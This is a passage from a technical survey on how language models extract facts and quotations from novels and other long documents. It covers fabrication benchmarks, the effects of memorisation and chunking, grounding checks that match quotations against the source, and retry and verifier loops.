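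Differences in the questions probably matter too. Eliav asked only about missing details of entities that do appear in the book, each with a unique name and a separate entry. Many of Roig's questions were about entities that did not exist, and the documents resembled one another, so a model could easily take a value from the wrong one. Format may also contribute, since it alone changed Haiku's recall by 48 points. Neither Eliav nor Roig tested their models on the other's questions, so the size of each effect is unknown. A novel has some of the difficulties of both, since characters may share a surname and the facts about them are not collected in one place.

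### Results on real fiction

Du and colleagues wrote their questions with the help of a language model and Wikipedia's plot summaries, then tested 12 models on the novels alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the complete text, answered 79.6% of the 1,124 questions correctly, and its accuracy stayed steady on longer books. GPT-4.1 scored 72.1% and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 49.6%, and both did worse on longer books. The answer key contains errors. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found 95 fully correct, and an example printed in the paper assigns a question about Toad, from *The Wind in the Willows*, to *Oliver Twist*.

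Some models that could fit the book in their context window still failed to follow a simple instruction to put the answer between two markers. The scoring program could not read the answer in 31% of cases for OpenAI's o1 and about 26% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with only 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Extraction is in some respects harder than answering one question about a book, because the model must find every relevant item without a hint about where to look. Graciotti, Pannach and colleagues (2025) tested extraction in *Llamas Don't Understand Fiction* by asking two open-weight models to list every death in 59 pieces of fan fiction based on Greek myths, and to name the victim, the killer and the manner of death. Experts had marked 246 deaths in the stories.

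Llama 3.1 70B got the best results, working from a summary it had first written to bring out the deaths. Its average F1 over the three fields was 0.45, and it got all three fields right for 25% of the deaths. When it named a victim it was usually right, with a precision of 0.86, but its recall was only 0.44. Missed deaths made up most of the errors. Deaths that a character reports in dialogue were especially hard. When the models read the full stories, Llama got none of these 38 deaths completely right, and DeepSeek-R1 70B got 5%.

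Graciotti and colleagues also found more errors in longer stories, although the longest has only 7,367 words. The median story has about 1,700 words, fewer than an average chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*. Splitting a novel into chapters would therefore not have prevented these errors. However, both models are old, and fiction that implies a death without stating it is a hard test.

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of accuracy on whole books. The researchers hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 new novels, averaging 121,000 tokens, to judge 3,158 claims from summaries by five models. Readers rated 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus as faithful to the book, 78% to 79% of those by two versions of GPT-4, and 70% of those by Mixtral. About half of the unfaithful claims that the researchers analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, so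 a reader could not simply point to a contradicting sentence.

Later work focuses more on what models leave out. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 16 novels averaging 101,000 tokens. They sorted the facts in each passage into themes, supporting points and fine details, and the models had the most trouble recalling the fine details. A passage's position in the book also affected the results. Names, places and quotations are mostly fine details, so a good whole-book summary is weak evidence that a model can extract them.

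The benchmark *STAGE* (2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It uses 151 film screenplays of about 30,000 words each, or perhaps 40,000 tokens. On questions that connect several scenes, GPT-5.5 had the best average accuracy, 62.5%, with a search program that selected scenes for it. Even when the search had found every relevant scene, models answered 27% to 30% of the questions incorrectly, most often when the order of events mattered.

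None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. The following table compares the main figures.

| Source and task | Length of text | Date of models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roig: trap questions on generated documents | 32,000 tokens | Available by late 2025 | Answers fabricated | 1.19% at best, median about 25% |
| Roig: the same | 200,000 tokens | Available by late 2025 | Answers fabricated | 10.25% at best |
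| Eliav: missing facts in an invented book | 2,000 to 512,000 tokens | In use in July 2026 | Answers fabricated | 0% |
| Eliav: stated facts in an invented book | 512,000 tokens | In use in July 2026 | Facts recalled | 67% to 100% |
| Du and colleagues: questions on novels | Up to 1 million tokens | Mid-2025 | Questions answered correctly | 79.6% at best |
| Graciotti and colleagues: deaths in short stories | 400 to 7,367 words | 2024 to early 2025 | Deaths with all fields right | 25% at best |
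| Kim and colleagues: summaries of novels | 121,000 tokens on average | Early 2024 | Claims faithful to the book | 70% to 91% |
| *STAGE*: questions on screenplays | About 30,000 words | 2026 | Questions answered correctly | 62.5% at best |

The rows are not directly comparable. A model writing a summary can leave out details it might get wrong, but a model asked to list every death has to cover them all. The fabrication rates count only questions without an answer, while the accuracy figures combine inventions, omissions and wrong choices. For a new pipeline, the most relevant row is the one with the most similar task, but it is a poor substitute for checking a sample of the pipeline's own output.

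### When the model already knows the book

Memorisation is a problem for all tests on published fiction, because a model may have learned about a famous book in training. A model asked where the ball in *Pride and Prejudice* takes place can answer "Meryton" from memory even if its chunk never names the town.

If a model fills in a location from its memory of a classic novel, a test can miss the fault because the record is correct and the pipeline appears to have found the location in the text. On a novel it doesn't know, the same model might leave the field empty or guess. Error rates measured on classics can therefore be too low for the unpublished manuscripts or private documents that a builder wants to process.

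A model's knowledge from training can also create errors, as Graciotti and colleagues found with a story about Cassandra. Llama 3.1's summary added that Clytemnestra kills Agamemnon in revenge for the death of their daughter Iphigenia, a motive that is part of the Greek myth but not of this story. From that summary, the extraction step produced a record in which Agamemnon stabs Iphigenia. Such errors are likely in fan fiction because it borrows famous characters and changes what happens to them. Sequels and modern retellings carry the same risk.

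One of several imperfect ways to control for memorisation is a closed-book test, in which the model answers without seeing the text. Du and colleagues gave four leading models such a test on their draft questions and discarded every question that any of them got right. This filter was the main reason that only 1,124 of 11,584 questions remained. In a final closed-book test on those questions, no model scored above 11.7%, so most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.6% must have come from reading the text. But Gemini was one of the four models used in the filter, and it still answered 10.4% of the questions correctly after getting them all wrong the first time. Failing to recall a fact once evidently does not prove that a model never learned it, and a passage from the book might help it recall more.

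In *STAGE*, removing the script lowered accuracy by 42 to 52 points. The benchmark also includes versions of the screenplays that replace character names and other identifying terms. Renaming had only small and uncertain effects on the answers, which suggests that the models were not relying much on familiar names. A model can still recognize a film from a distinctive plot.

A model can't already know an invented book, but invented books are less realistic. The Book of Veyra, for example, has no dialogue, irony or unnamed speakers. Kim and colleagues instead chose novels from 2023 and 2024, which were realistic and too new for the models to have trained on. This protection is temporary because companies train new models on later text, so a 2026 model may know those 26 novels or their reviews. Obscure old books remain useful as a control for longer, but those on Project Gutenberg may be in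 the training data too. An unpublished text is a better test than any of these if the pipeline's builder has access to one and knows someone willing to annotate a few chapters.

### Whole books or chunks

The evidence on fabrication and recall favours short inputs. Most of the models Roig tested fabricated less at 32,000 tokens than at 128,000, and the models Eliav tested recalled almost everything from inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. A 160,000-token novel would need five calls at 32,000 tokens, or 40 at 4,000.

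More calls make a failure more likely. If one call in a hundred returns an unusable answer, the chance of at least one failure is 5% over five calls and 33% over 40. But with 40 calls, each failure loses only a fortieth of the book, and the program can repeat the call with little computation. The more serious drawback of chunking is lost context, such as a speaker's name or an event 20 chapters earlier that explains a remark.

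To measure how much having the whole novel helps, Du and colleagues compared giving the model the full text with two methods that first divide it into 512-token chunks. In the simpler method, a search program selects the three chunks most similar to the question. In the other, the model can search up to eight times and change its query based on what it finds.

| Model | Whole book | Repeated search | Single search |
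|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% | 60.6% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 58.1% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 53.8% | 63.1% | 53.8% |
| o1 | 51.7% | 64.4% | 55.6% |

The scores for Claude and o1 cover only the novels short enough for their context windows, so they can be compared across a row but not down a column. The models with million-token windows did much better when given the whole book. Claude and o1 did better with repeated searches, partly because whole books caused so many of the formatting failures described above. Du and colleagues tested retrieval, whereas an extraction pipeline normally processes every chunk in turn and so cannot miss a passage because a search failed to find it. These figures may therefore exaggerate how much chunking would lower scores.

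A pipeline can restore some context by passing a running record from one chunk to the next. *STAGE* tests something close to this by having models update a description of a character as the screenplay proceeds. GPT-5.5 captured 78.8% of the new developments when each update started from a correct description of the story so far, and 76.5% when it started from the model's own previous description. The small Llama 3.1 8B lost much more, falling from 36.8% to 23.2%. The models mostly dropped earlier developments and seldom contradicted them. A running record is therefore a reasonable aid for a strong model, but a weak model's record will have more and more gaps in later chapters.

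Chunk size can vary by field. A chapter is enough for extracting a quotation or listing the characters present in a scene, since that information is usually in the passage itself. Determining whether a character has changed since the opening, or which earlier promise a letter refers to, may require the whole book and a model that has proved reliable at that length. Smaller chunks are not always safer, even for local facts, as Mian and colleagues found when they divided their counting task too finely.

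## Checking quotations and values against the source

A model may return altered or invented quotations whether it reads a whole book or one chapter. A program can catch many of them with a grounding check, which searches the source text for the cited evidence. The check needs no second model and takes very little compute, so a pipeline can run it on every record. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult because models often copy a passage correctly except for a line break or a quotation mark. The Story Ribbons pipeline accepts only exact matches, while other pipelines try several tests in turn, from the strictest to the loosest.

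### From exact to approximate matching

A typical check runs as follows and stops at the first success:

1. Search the source for the quotation exactly as the model wrote it.
2. Normalise both texts and search again. The program puts everything in lower case, turns line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces, and uses one style of quotation mark. It may also drop punctuation.
3. Split the quotation into fragments wherever it has an ellipsis, and search for each one. All of them must occur, preferably in order and close together.
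4. Find the passage most similar to the quotation, score the similarity, and accept the quotation if the score reaches a set threshold.
5. Otherwise, the quotation fails.

A common similarity score is 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, and L is the length of the longer string.

Darcy's altered line, "She is tolerable, but not pretty enough to tempt me", fails the exact search, as it would in Story Ribbons. Normalising removes the punctuation, but "pretty" still doesn't match Austen's "handsome". The quotation has no ellipsis, so the third step doesn't split it. In the fourth step, the program finds Austen's sentence, which is 52 characters long after normalising. Changing "handsome" to "pretty" takes eight edits, so the similarity is 1 − 8/52, or about 85%. The quotation passes at a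 threshold of 80% but fails at 90%.

Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, used a stricter version to build a dataset of 1,915 legal questions and answers from Canadian federal law. One model wrote the questions and another answered them, and both had to quote the statute. A program then sorted the quotations into six tiers:

| Tier | What the program finds in the statute | Result |
|---|---|---|
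| Exact | The quotation, character for character | Kept |
| Normalised | The same text, ignoring white space and markdown emphasis | Kept |
| Cleaned | The same text, also ignoring quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation | Kept |
| Assembled | Every fragment of the quotation, in separate places | Kept |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments | Removed |
| Unsupported | None of the above | Removed |

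The researchers noticed that the answering model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, leaving out the text between them. This is a valid way to quote a statute, but a plain search would have classified the result as a fabrication, so they added the "assembled" tier. They did not include approximate matching. That choice suits statutes because approximate matching could accept a quotation that replaces "shall" with "may", which changes only a few characters but alters the law.

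### Honest quotations that fail

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) measured how often strict matching fails. Six models answered 67 veterinary questions and supported their claims with excerpts from research articles, giving line numbers for each. A program looked for each excerpt on those lines, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the unmatched ones into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications.

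| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Also allowing ellipses and formatting differences | Also allowing faithful paraphrases | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 93.8% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 96.5% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 91.0% | 98.1% | 1.9% |
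| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 62.1% | 85.5% | 14.5% |

Most of the excerpts that failed were not fabricated. GPT-5.4 often shortened excerpts with ellipses, and accepting the ellipses alone raised its score from 80% to 93%. Another 8% of Mistral's excerpts appeared word for word in the cited article but on a different line.

The sorting matched human labels on 89 of 100 failed excerpts and identified about 16 of the 19 fabrications among them. Gemini sorted its own failures, so its very low remainder deserves some caution.

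By these figures, a pipeline that deleted every excerpt that fails the exact test would lose about 74 of Gemini's 1,106 excerpts, of which only about two were fabricated. For Mistral, it would lose about 1,240 of 2,118, including about 310 fabrications. A strict check is therefore most wasteful with a good model, because nearly everything it removes is not fabricated. Whether a paraphrase is acceptable depends on the use. A vet who needs a fact may not mind one, but a literary scholar cannot print a paraphrase as Austen's words.

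Looser tiers recover many genuine quotations, and a test by Xu and colleagues suggests that they can do so without accepting many false ones. They trained a small model on their dataset and checked 344 quotations from its answers. When the check ignored only differences in white space, 68.9% matched, and the looser tiers raised this to 80.2%. When the model had to answer without seeing the statute, it invented most of its quotations, and the looser tiers raised the match rate by only one percentage point, from 15.8% to 16.8%.

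Quotations from novels are harder to check because narration often interrupts speech. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Bingley tells Darcy, "I would not be so fastidious as you are for a kingdom!", but the words identifying him as the speaker come before "for a kingdom". If a model returns only the speech, the quotation is correct, but exact and normalised searches both fail to find it. Splitting at ellipses doesn't help, since the quotation has none. The program has to split the quotation where the match breaks off.

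Some failures come from faults in the check itself. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) describes a database of traits, such as size and toxicity, for about 410,000 tropical plants and animals. A model extracted the traits from short descriptions in Chinese and gave a quotation as evidence for nearly every one. When Wang searched the descriptions for all 5,427,588 quotations, 90.12% matched exactly.

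One trait, a species' status under the CITES treaty on wildlife trade, accounted for 37% of the failures. The model had often taken its evidence for this trait from a separate data field, which the search did not cover. Without that trait, the match rate was 93.49%. Quotations containing double quotation marks also failed to match, because the database stored the descriptions as JSON, which puts a backslash before each such mark. The same fault could affect far more quotations in a novel full of dialogue.

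Wang does not count the failures by cause. About 246,000 records took their evidence from the separate field, so even if all of them failed, they would explain less than half of the 536,231 failures. The pipeline had run an exact search before saving any record, and had rejected 1,025,226 proposed values, about 15% of the total. The saved records should all have passed that search, so many of the later failures probably arose because the two searches read the text in different forms. A builder can look for such faults by running the check on a few hundred sentences copied from the source, all of which should pass.

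### False quotations that pass

A similarity score compares characters without regard to meaning. If a model drops the word "not" from Darcy's sentence, the meaning is reversed, but only four characters disappear, including a space, and the similarity is 92%. The harmless change from "handsome" to "pretty" scored 85%, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts the reversal. In a 300-character quotation, dropping "not" would leave a similarity of almost 99%.

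Stricter tiers can also accept a reversed meaning:

| Quotation in the record | First test it passes | Faithful to Austen? |
|---|---|---|
| "She is tolerable: but not handsome enough to tempt me" | Exact | Yes |
| "she is tolerable but not handsome enough to tempt me" | Normalised | Yes |
| "She is tolerable … not handsome enough to tempt me" | Joined fragments | Yes |
| "She is tolerable, but not pretty enough to tempt me" | Approximate, 85% | One word is wrong |
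| "She is tolerable, but handsome enough to tempt me" | Approximate, 92% | No, the meaning is reversed |
| "She is … handsome enough to tempt me" | Joined fragments | No, the meaning is reversed |
| "handsome enough to tempt me" | Exact | No, the meaning is reversed |

The last quotation comes from the sentence but is cut just after "not". A program can reduce this risk by extending every match to the full sentence before storing it.

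Joining fragments can also create a sentence that nobody spoke. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse interviews with parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and with practitioners who worked with such parents. De Paoli traced all 21 quotations in a sample to the transcripts, but in four of them the model had left out words without marking the gap. One practitioner complained that a therapy programme never had "any childcare or school holidays or whatever" and, after a false start, added "we need to be able to provide". The model joined the pieces into "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide." De Paoli regards this as ordinary tightening, and the meaning is close to the original, but a researcher who printed it would be misquoting the speaker.

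Short strings can also match by accident. "I am sure" would pass the check in almost any novel, whichever speaker the record named. The quotations in Wang's database average 17 characters, which is a meaningful phrase in Chinese but would be only three or four words in English. A longer source gives a short string more places to match, so a check should require a minimum length and search only the chapter or scene that the record cites.

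Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, used a loose check for biblical quotations in a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels. A program searched the entire King James Bible for four-word fragments of each quotation. Applied to *Pride and Prejudice*, the same method would find three of the seven four-word fragments in the "pretty" version of Darcy's line, including "enough to tempt me". The altered quotation would pass if a single fragment were enough, but Cameron does not specify how many had to match.

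Approximate matching is safer when the pipeline uses it to locate a passage and then stores the source's words. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Are the Facts?*, where they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the court's description of the crime from Slovak criminal verdicts. The descriptions averaged 1,257 characters. In a sample of 100, 26 were identical to the source and another 71 were 95% to 99% similar, so an exact check would have rejected 74 descriptions, nearly all of them close copies. The program instead replaced each extracted description with the matching passage from the verdict.

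For Darcy's line, this repair would restore "handsome" and the missing "not". It would not correct an emotion label that the model based on the altered version, so the pipeline should recheck any field that relies on a repaired quotation.

The nearest passage can also be the wrong one. If a model invented the line "Not handsome enough to dance with me" for Darcy, the closest match, at 92%, would be Mrs. Bennet's later exclamation, "Not handsome enough to dance with!" Replacing the invented line with hers would turn a fabrication into a misattribution, which is harder to detect.

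### References, names and numbers

Some fields hold items that a separate program can list in full, such as the laws and cases a judgment cites. The check can then compare the model's list with the program's. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, built such a check for a pipeline that used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal issues from about 330,000 Italian tax judgments.

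The program first looks for each of the model's references in the judgment, ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation. If that fails, a citation parser called Linkoln converts both the model's references and those in the judgment to standard identifiers. This lets "DPR 633/72" match a longer citation of the same presidential decree. If that also fails, the program searches for the reference's number and then for its year within 100 characters of that number. It removes references that fail all three tests.

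General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year. For these, two tax-law experts compiled a list of 182 accepted principles. The program keeps a principle only if it is on the list and appears in the judgment.

The experts evaluated the check on 50 judgments, from which the model had extracted 264 references:

| | References | Hallucinated | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
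| Before the check | 264 | 31 | 11.7% |
| After the check | 228 | 2 | 0.9% |

The check removed 29 of the 31 hallucinated references and 7 of the 233 valid ones. The two hallucinated references it missed were invented court decisions whose number and year appeared together in the judgment, but under a different court.

Twenty of the 31 hallucinations were supposed principles. Twelve of these were real phrases from the judgment that did not name a legal principle, so a text search alone would have accepted them. The list of principles made it possible to catch them.

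Novels have closed sets too, such as the chapter numbers and, once someone has compiled a list, the characters. Checking names against that list would catch a character from another novel, such as Mr. Knightley from *Emma*, but not one of the novel's own characters placed in the wrong scene. In Wang's pipeline, a check against permitted traits and values rejected only 9,546 proposals, while the quotation search rejected more than a million.

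Numbers need their own normalising. If a record gives Darcy's income as 10,000 pounds a year, a search for "10000" finds nothing because Austen wrote "ten thousand a year". A program that converts number words will find the amount, but it will also find the ten thousand pounds that Mr. Bennet thinks Wickham would demand to marry Lydia. Requiring Darcy's name nearby would separate the two, but his name and income are about 200 characters apart in Chapter III, so the 100-character window that worked for legal citations would reject a correct value. Builders have to set such limits by testing them on the source text.

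### What a pass proves

An exact match proves that the words are in the source, and an approximate match proves only that similar words are. Neither shows that the rest of the record is correct. Suppose the pipeline returns this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Mr. Darcy |
| Emotion | Contempt |
| Quotation | "I would not be so fastidious as you are for a kingdom!" |

Both parts of the quotation are in Chapter III, so a check that joins fragments accepts the record. But the record has the wrong speaker and the wrong emotion. Bingley says these words to Darcy, and the program skipped the words between the fragments that name Bingley. A rule that checked those words would catch the wrong speaker here, but it could not catch one for the "tolerable" line, where the narrator calls the speaker only "he".

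A quotation from the right speaker may also fail to support the claim. Darcy does say "She is tolerable" about Elizabeth, but the remark is poor evidence for a record stating that he admires her at the ball. Catching this kind of error requires a support check, in which a person or model judges whether the quotation supports the claim. Wang checked 100 records by hand and found that the quotation supported the value in every one. This is encouraging, but Wang was the only judge and had built the pipeline, and the sample left out the traits related to safety. Another model had written the species descriptions, so a value could match its evidence and still be false.

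Even a real quotation that concerns the right subject may not be the best evidence. Piccioli and colleagues asked the experts which references mattered to each legal issue. After the check, fewer than 1% of the references were hallucinated, but only 72% to 74% were relevant. Most of the others appeared in the judgment but had no bearing on the issue. The two experts judged relevance consistently, agreeing almost completely on which references qualified. The model also explained why the judge cited certain references, and about one in five of these explanations was wrong.

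A model can perform the support check, but reliability varies between models. Kartáč and colleagues divided a sample of the veterinary answers into 4,986 claims, and three annotators with veterinary training judged whether the excerpts supported each one. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The verdicts of the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, correlated at 0.78 with the annotators' average, while those of the weakest, Nemotron 3 Nano, correlated at 0.40. The weakest models were too lenient, so using one as a verifier would let many unsupported claims through.

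## Asking again: retries and verifier loops

Once a check finds bad records, the pipeline must do something with them. Story Ribbons replaces a bad quotation, and the pipeline for Italian tax judgments deletes a bad reference. Many other pipelines re-query the model, which means calling it again for the item that failed, usually with the reason for the failure. Re-querying can recover a correct value that deletion would lose, but the model may also invent a value on the new call.

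### Retrying until the format is valid

The simplest loop checks only the form of the model's output. A program parses the output and compares it with the schema. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, the program adds the error message to the request and calls the model again, up to a fixed number of times. Python developers often write the schema with Pydantic, a library that checks data and reports each violation.

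*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects measurements of solar cells from research articles. The pipeline uses Claude Sonnet 4 and allows at most three retries, each of which includes the history of earlier errors. Once a record fits the schema, two further checks examine its content and remove data without asking the model again.

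The first check searches the article for each number. An efficiency of 21.3% passes if the article contains "21.3", "21%" or "0.213", and the program removes any number it can't find in a form like these. The second check tests whether each cell's numbers are physically consistent. In the pipeline's units, efficiency should equal current density × voltage × fill factor / 100, and the program discards the cell if the two differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

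Suppose an article describes two solar cells, and the model combines a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80 from one with an efficiency of 19.5% from the other. All four numbers are in the article, so the search accepts them. But the formula gives an efficiency of 21.1%, not 19.5%, so the program discards the record. Data from novels can rarely be checked with such an equation, although ages and dates sometimes allow a similar test.

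After filtering, 99.6% of the cells the model extracted satisfied the formula, compared with 82.2% of those that people had entered by hand in an older database. The pipeline enforces the formula, so this comparison doesn't show that the model extracts data more accurately than people do.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured how often retries fix format errors. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema and up to three retries. About 76% of first attempts were valid, and with retries, 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps.

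Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 incomplete runs. None of its 475 first attempts passed, because it put each one inside a markdown code fence (the marks that set off code in a document). It eventually produced a valid answer in 451 cases. In the other 24, one text field was too long from the start, but the parser stopped at the fence, so the first error message reported only invalid JSON. In 23 of these cases, the program reported the excessive length only once, before the final attempt.

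Verma proposes removing the fence with a rule and validating what is inside before writing the error message, but did not test this. Sometimes it is better to change the schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 18 answers rejected for length, many of them only slightly over the limit, and all 18 passed when Verma checked them again with higher limits.

### Valid records with empty or invented content

Retries of this kind can produce a correctly formatted but useless record. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarized industrial shift logs for the next crew. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. The model left out some sections and returned empty lists for others.

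The developers found that over half of the fields, such as timestamps and severity levels, had an exact value in the log. They used ordinary code to copy those values and asked the model only for judgments, such as which section an entry belonged in. The share of summaries that met the requirements rose from 0% to 47%.

In every summary that still failed, the operator had logged no system conditions during the shift. Asking the model again could not have helped because there was nothing to extract, and repeatedly demanding an entry would have encouraged the model to invent one. The developers instead had the program record what it had examined and that it had found nothing. Compliance then reached 100%. Compliance measures only whether the sections are filled, so this result doesn't show that the model's judgments are right. The tests used 15 synthetic logs.

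In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how much requiring a field leads models to invent content for it. Thirteen models were given a social-media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies, and had to describe the public's reaction. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

| Model | In prose | Schema with an "insufficient evidence" option | Schema without that option |
|---|---|---|---|
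| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 always invented a reaction when it had no other way to answer, but almost never did otherwise. Under the strict schema, instructing it not to infer sentiment made no difference. The open-weight models mostly did not use the "insufficient evidence" option, so a builder who adds one should test whether the chosen model uses it.

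Haiku's 0% came from refusing to fill in the strict schema in all 40 trials and explaining why in prose. A program that expects JSON would treat this honest answer as a format error, and a retry loop would ask again. Usman did not test what happens next, but a model asked repeatedly for valid JSON may well invent a value.

The type of field also affects whether a model invents a value. In a second test, the input was a support ticket for an untranscribed phone call. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. In the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that none was available. Every fixed list should therefore include a value such as "not stated". The loop also needs to distinguish an absent field from an explicit null, as Ferguson and colleagues do, because an absent field is a reason to ask again but a null may be the correct answer.

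### The general loop

A loop that also checks content follows the same pattern as a format retry, with more ways to end:

```
record   = extract(chunk, schema)
record   = fix_format_by_rule(record)
problems = check(record, chunk)
rounds   = 0

while problems remain and rounds < limit:
    failed = the fields named in problems
    answer = re_query(chunk, failed, problems)
    rounds = rounds + 1
    if answer is the same as before:
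        leave the loop
    put answer into record
    problems = check(record, chunk)

if no problems remain:               keep the record
else if the field may be empty:      set it to null, log the old value
else if a person can review it:      send it to that person
else:                                drop the record and log it
```

Suppose the record of the ball quotes Darcy as saying "She is tolerable, but not pretty enough to tempt me." The check can't find these words, so the program sends the chapter again, with a note that the quotation is not in the text and a request for Darcy's exact words, or null if no line fits. If the model returns Austen's sentence, the record passes. If it repeats the misquotation, the loop ends and the program sets the quotation to null or sends it to a person. If it invents a different line each time, the loop ends at the retry limit.

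**Giving the reason.** At a temperature of zero, an identical request usually produces an identical answer, so the second request has to contain something new. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a verifier for figures from company accounts. It recalculates the figure from the company's filed data and reports which values conflict with the answer and whether the answer is too high or too low. For example, Apple's operating expenses for 2025 were $62,151 million, the sum of two items in its accounts. If a model gave the 2024 total of $57,467 million, a message naming the two 2025 items would help it find the mistake, while "incorrect, try again" would not.

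**Asking only about the failed field.** A model that rewrites the whole record may change fields that were right. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (Fang, Lü and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that extracts the thickness and material of each layer in a type of semiconductor laser. In one case the model wrote widths of 3.8 and 13.0 as 0.38 and 1.3, probably because it confused two units of length. When a value falls outside the permitted range, the pipeline asks the model again about only that field and gives it the expected units and range. The pipeline removes markdown fences with a fixed rule, without calling the model.

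The program should still recheck the whole record afterwards, because a new value may not fit the old ones. If the model replaces Darcy's quotation with one of Bingley's, the speaker field becomes wrong. Fang and colleagues met a related problem when they combined several models' answers by voting on each field separately. The combined answers were slightly worse than those of the best single model, and they found that the voting had separated materials from their compositions.

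**Extracting in stages.** Some pipelines divide the work into narrow questions from the start, to keep an early mistake from affecting later fields. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that first checks whether the text contains an object of a given type, then identifies which of its fields the text mentions, and only then extracts the values. Each stage has its own check and retries. For the exchange at the ball, the second stage should find that Elizabeth says nothing, so the third would not try to extract her words.

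Petrov and colleagues illustrate the potential benefit of retries with a record of 20 fields, each with a 97% chance of being right. Only 54% of such records would be entirely right after one attempt, but 98% would be if every wrong field got a second attempt. This assumes that the check catches every error and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the check caught only half of the errors, 73% of records would be entirely right.

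Petrov and colleagues measured smaller gains. On a set of insurance claims, the staged pipeline got every field right for 50.0% of claims, and adding a second model as a judge raised this to 62.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61.7% in a single pass, and the one-point difference from the judged pipeline is well within the variation between runs. Petrov and colleagues work for the company behind the pipeline, so an independent test would be useful.

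**Deciding when to stop.** *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) describes a loop that stops when no fields are missing, the confidence score is high enough, or it has completed a set number of rounds. The first condition is safe only if an explicit null counts as an answer. Otherwise the loop keeps asking for facts that the source doesn't contain. It is also sensible to stop when an answer comes back unchanged, but that isn't evidence that the answer is right, since the model may be repeating its mistake.

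Deleting a rejected value is risky if the verifier makes mistakes. The pipeline in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) often found the right information in its first pass, but the verification step then replaced it with null. This mainly affected information spread over several parts of an article. If the pipeline keeps the old value in a log, someone can restore it.

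The verifier can also supply the replacement, which saves a call. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a grading model received the document and the extracted values, scored each value and corrected those it judged wrong. The share of values that matched the answer key rose from 73.3% to 80.5%. No later step checked the grader's corrections, and the net gain does not show how many correct values the grader replaced with wrong ones.

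### A verifier loop on clinical notes

The fullest measurements of such a loop come from medicine. In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that reads the clinical notes of patients aged 18 to 49. It looks for six symptoms that can be early signs of colorectal cancer, and for a family history of the disease. The work is divided among four roles:

1. The Extractor answers yes or no for each of the seven findings and quotes evidence from the note.
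2. The Claim Composer puts the answers into a standard form. It does not see the note, so it cannot add evidence or change an answer.
3. The Verifier checks each claim against the full note.
4. The Refiner takes each claim that failed, with the reason, and proposes a corrected answer.

The Verifier checks yes and no answers differently. For a yes, it first runs a grounding check, which compares the quoted evidence with the note by several methods, from exact search to similarity of meaning. It then runs a support check, in which a language model judges whether the evidence concerns this patient, is still current and directly supports the finding. A no usually has no evidence to check, so the Verifier searches the note for signs that the finding is present, ignoring resolved problems and statements such as "denies rectal bleeding".

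If the Refiner changes a no to a yes, it must supply a quotation that occurs in the note, or the answer reverts to no. A claim whose answer has changed returns to the Verifier. If the Refiner leaves the answer unchanged, the claim exits the loop. After five rounds, an unresolved claim keeps its current answer, and the pipeline flags it for human review.

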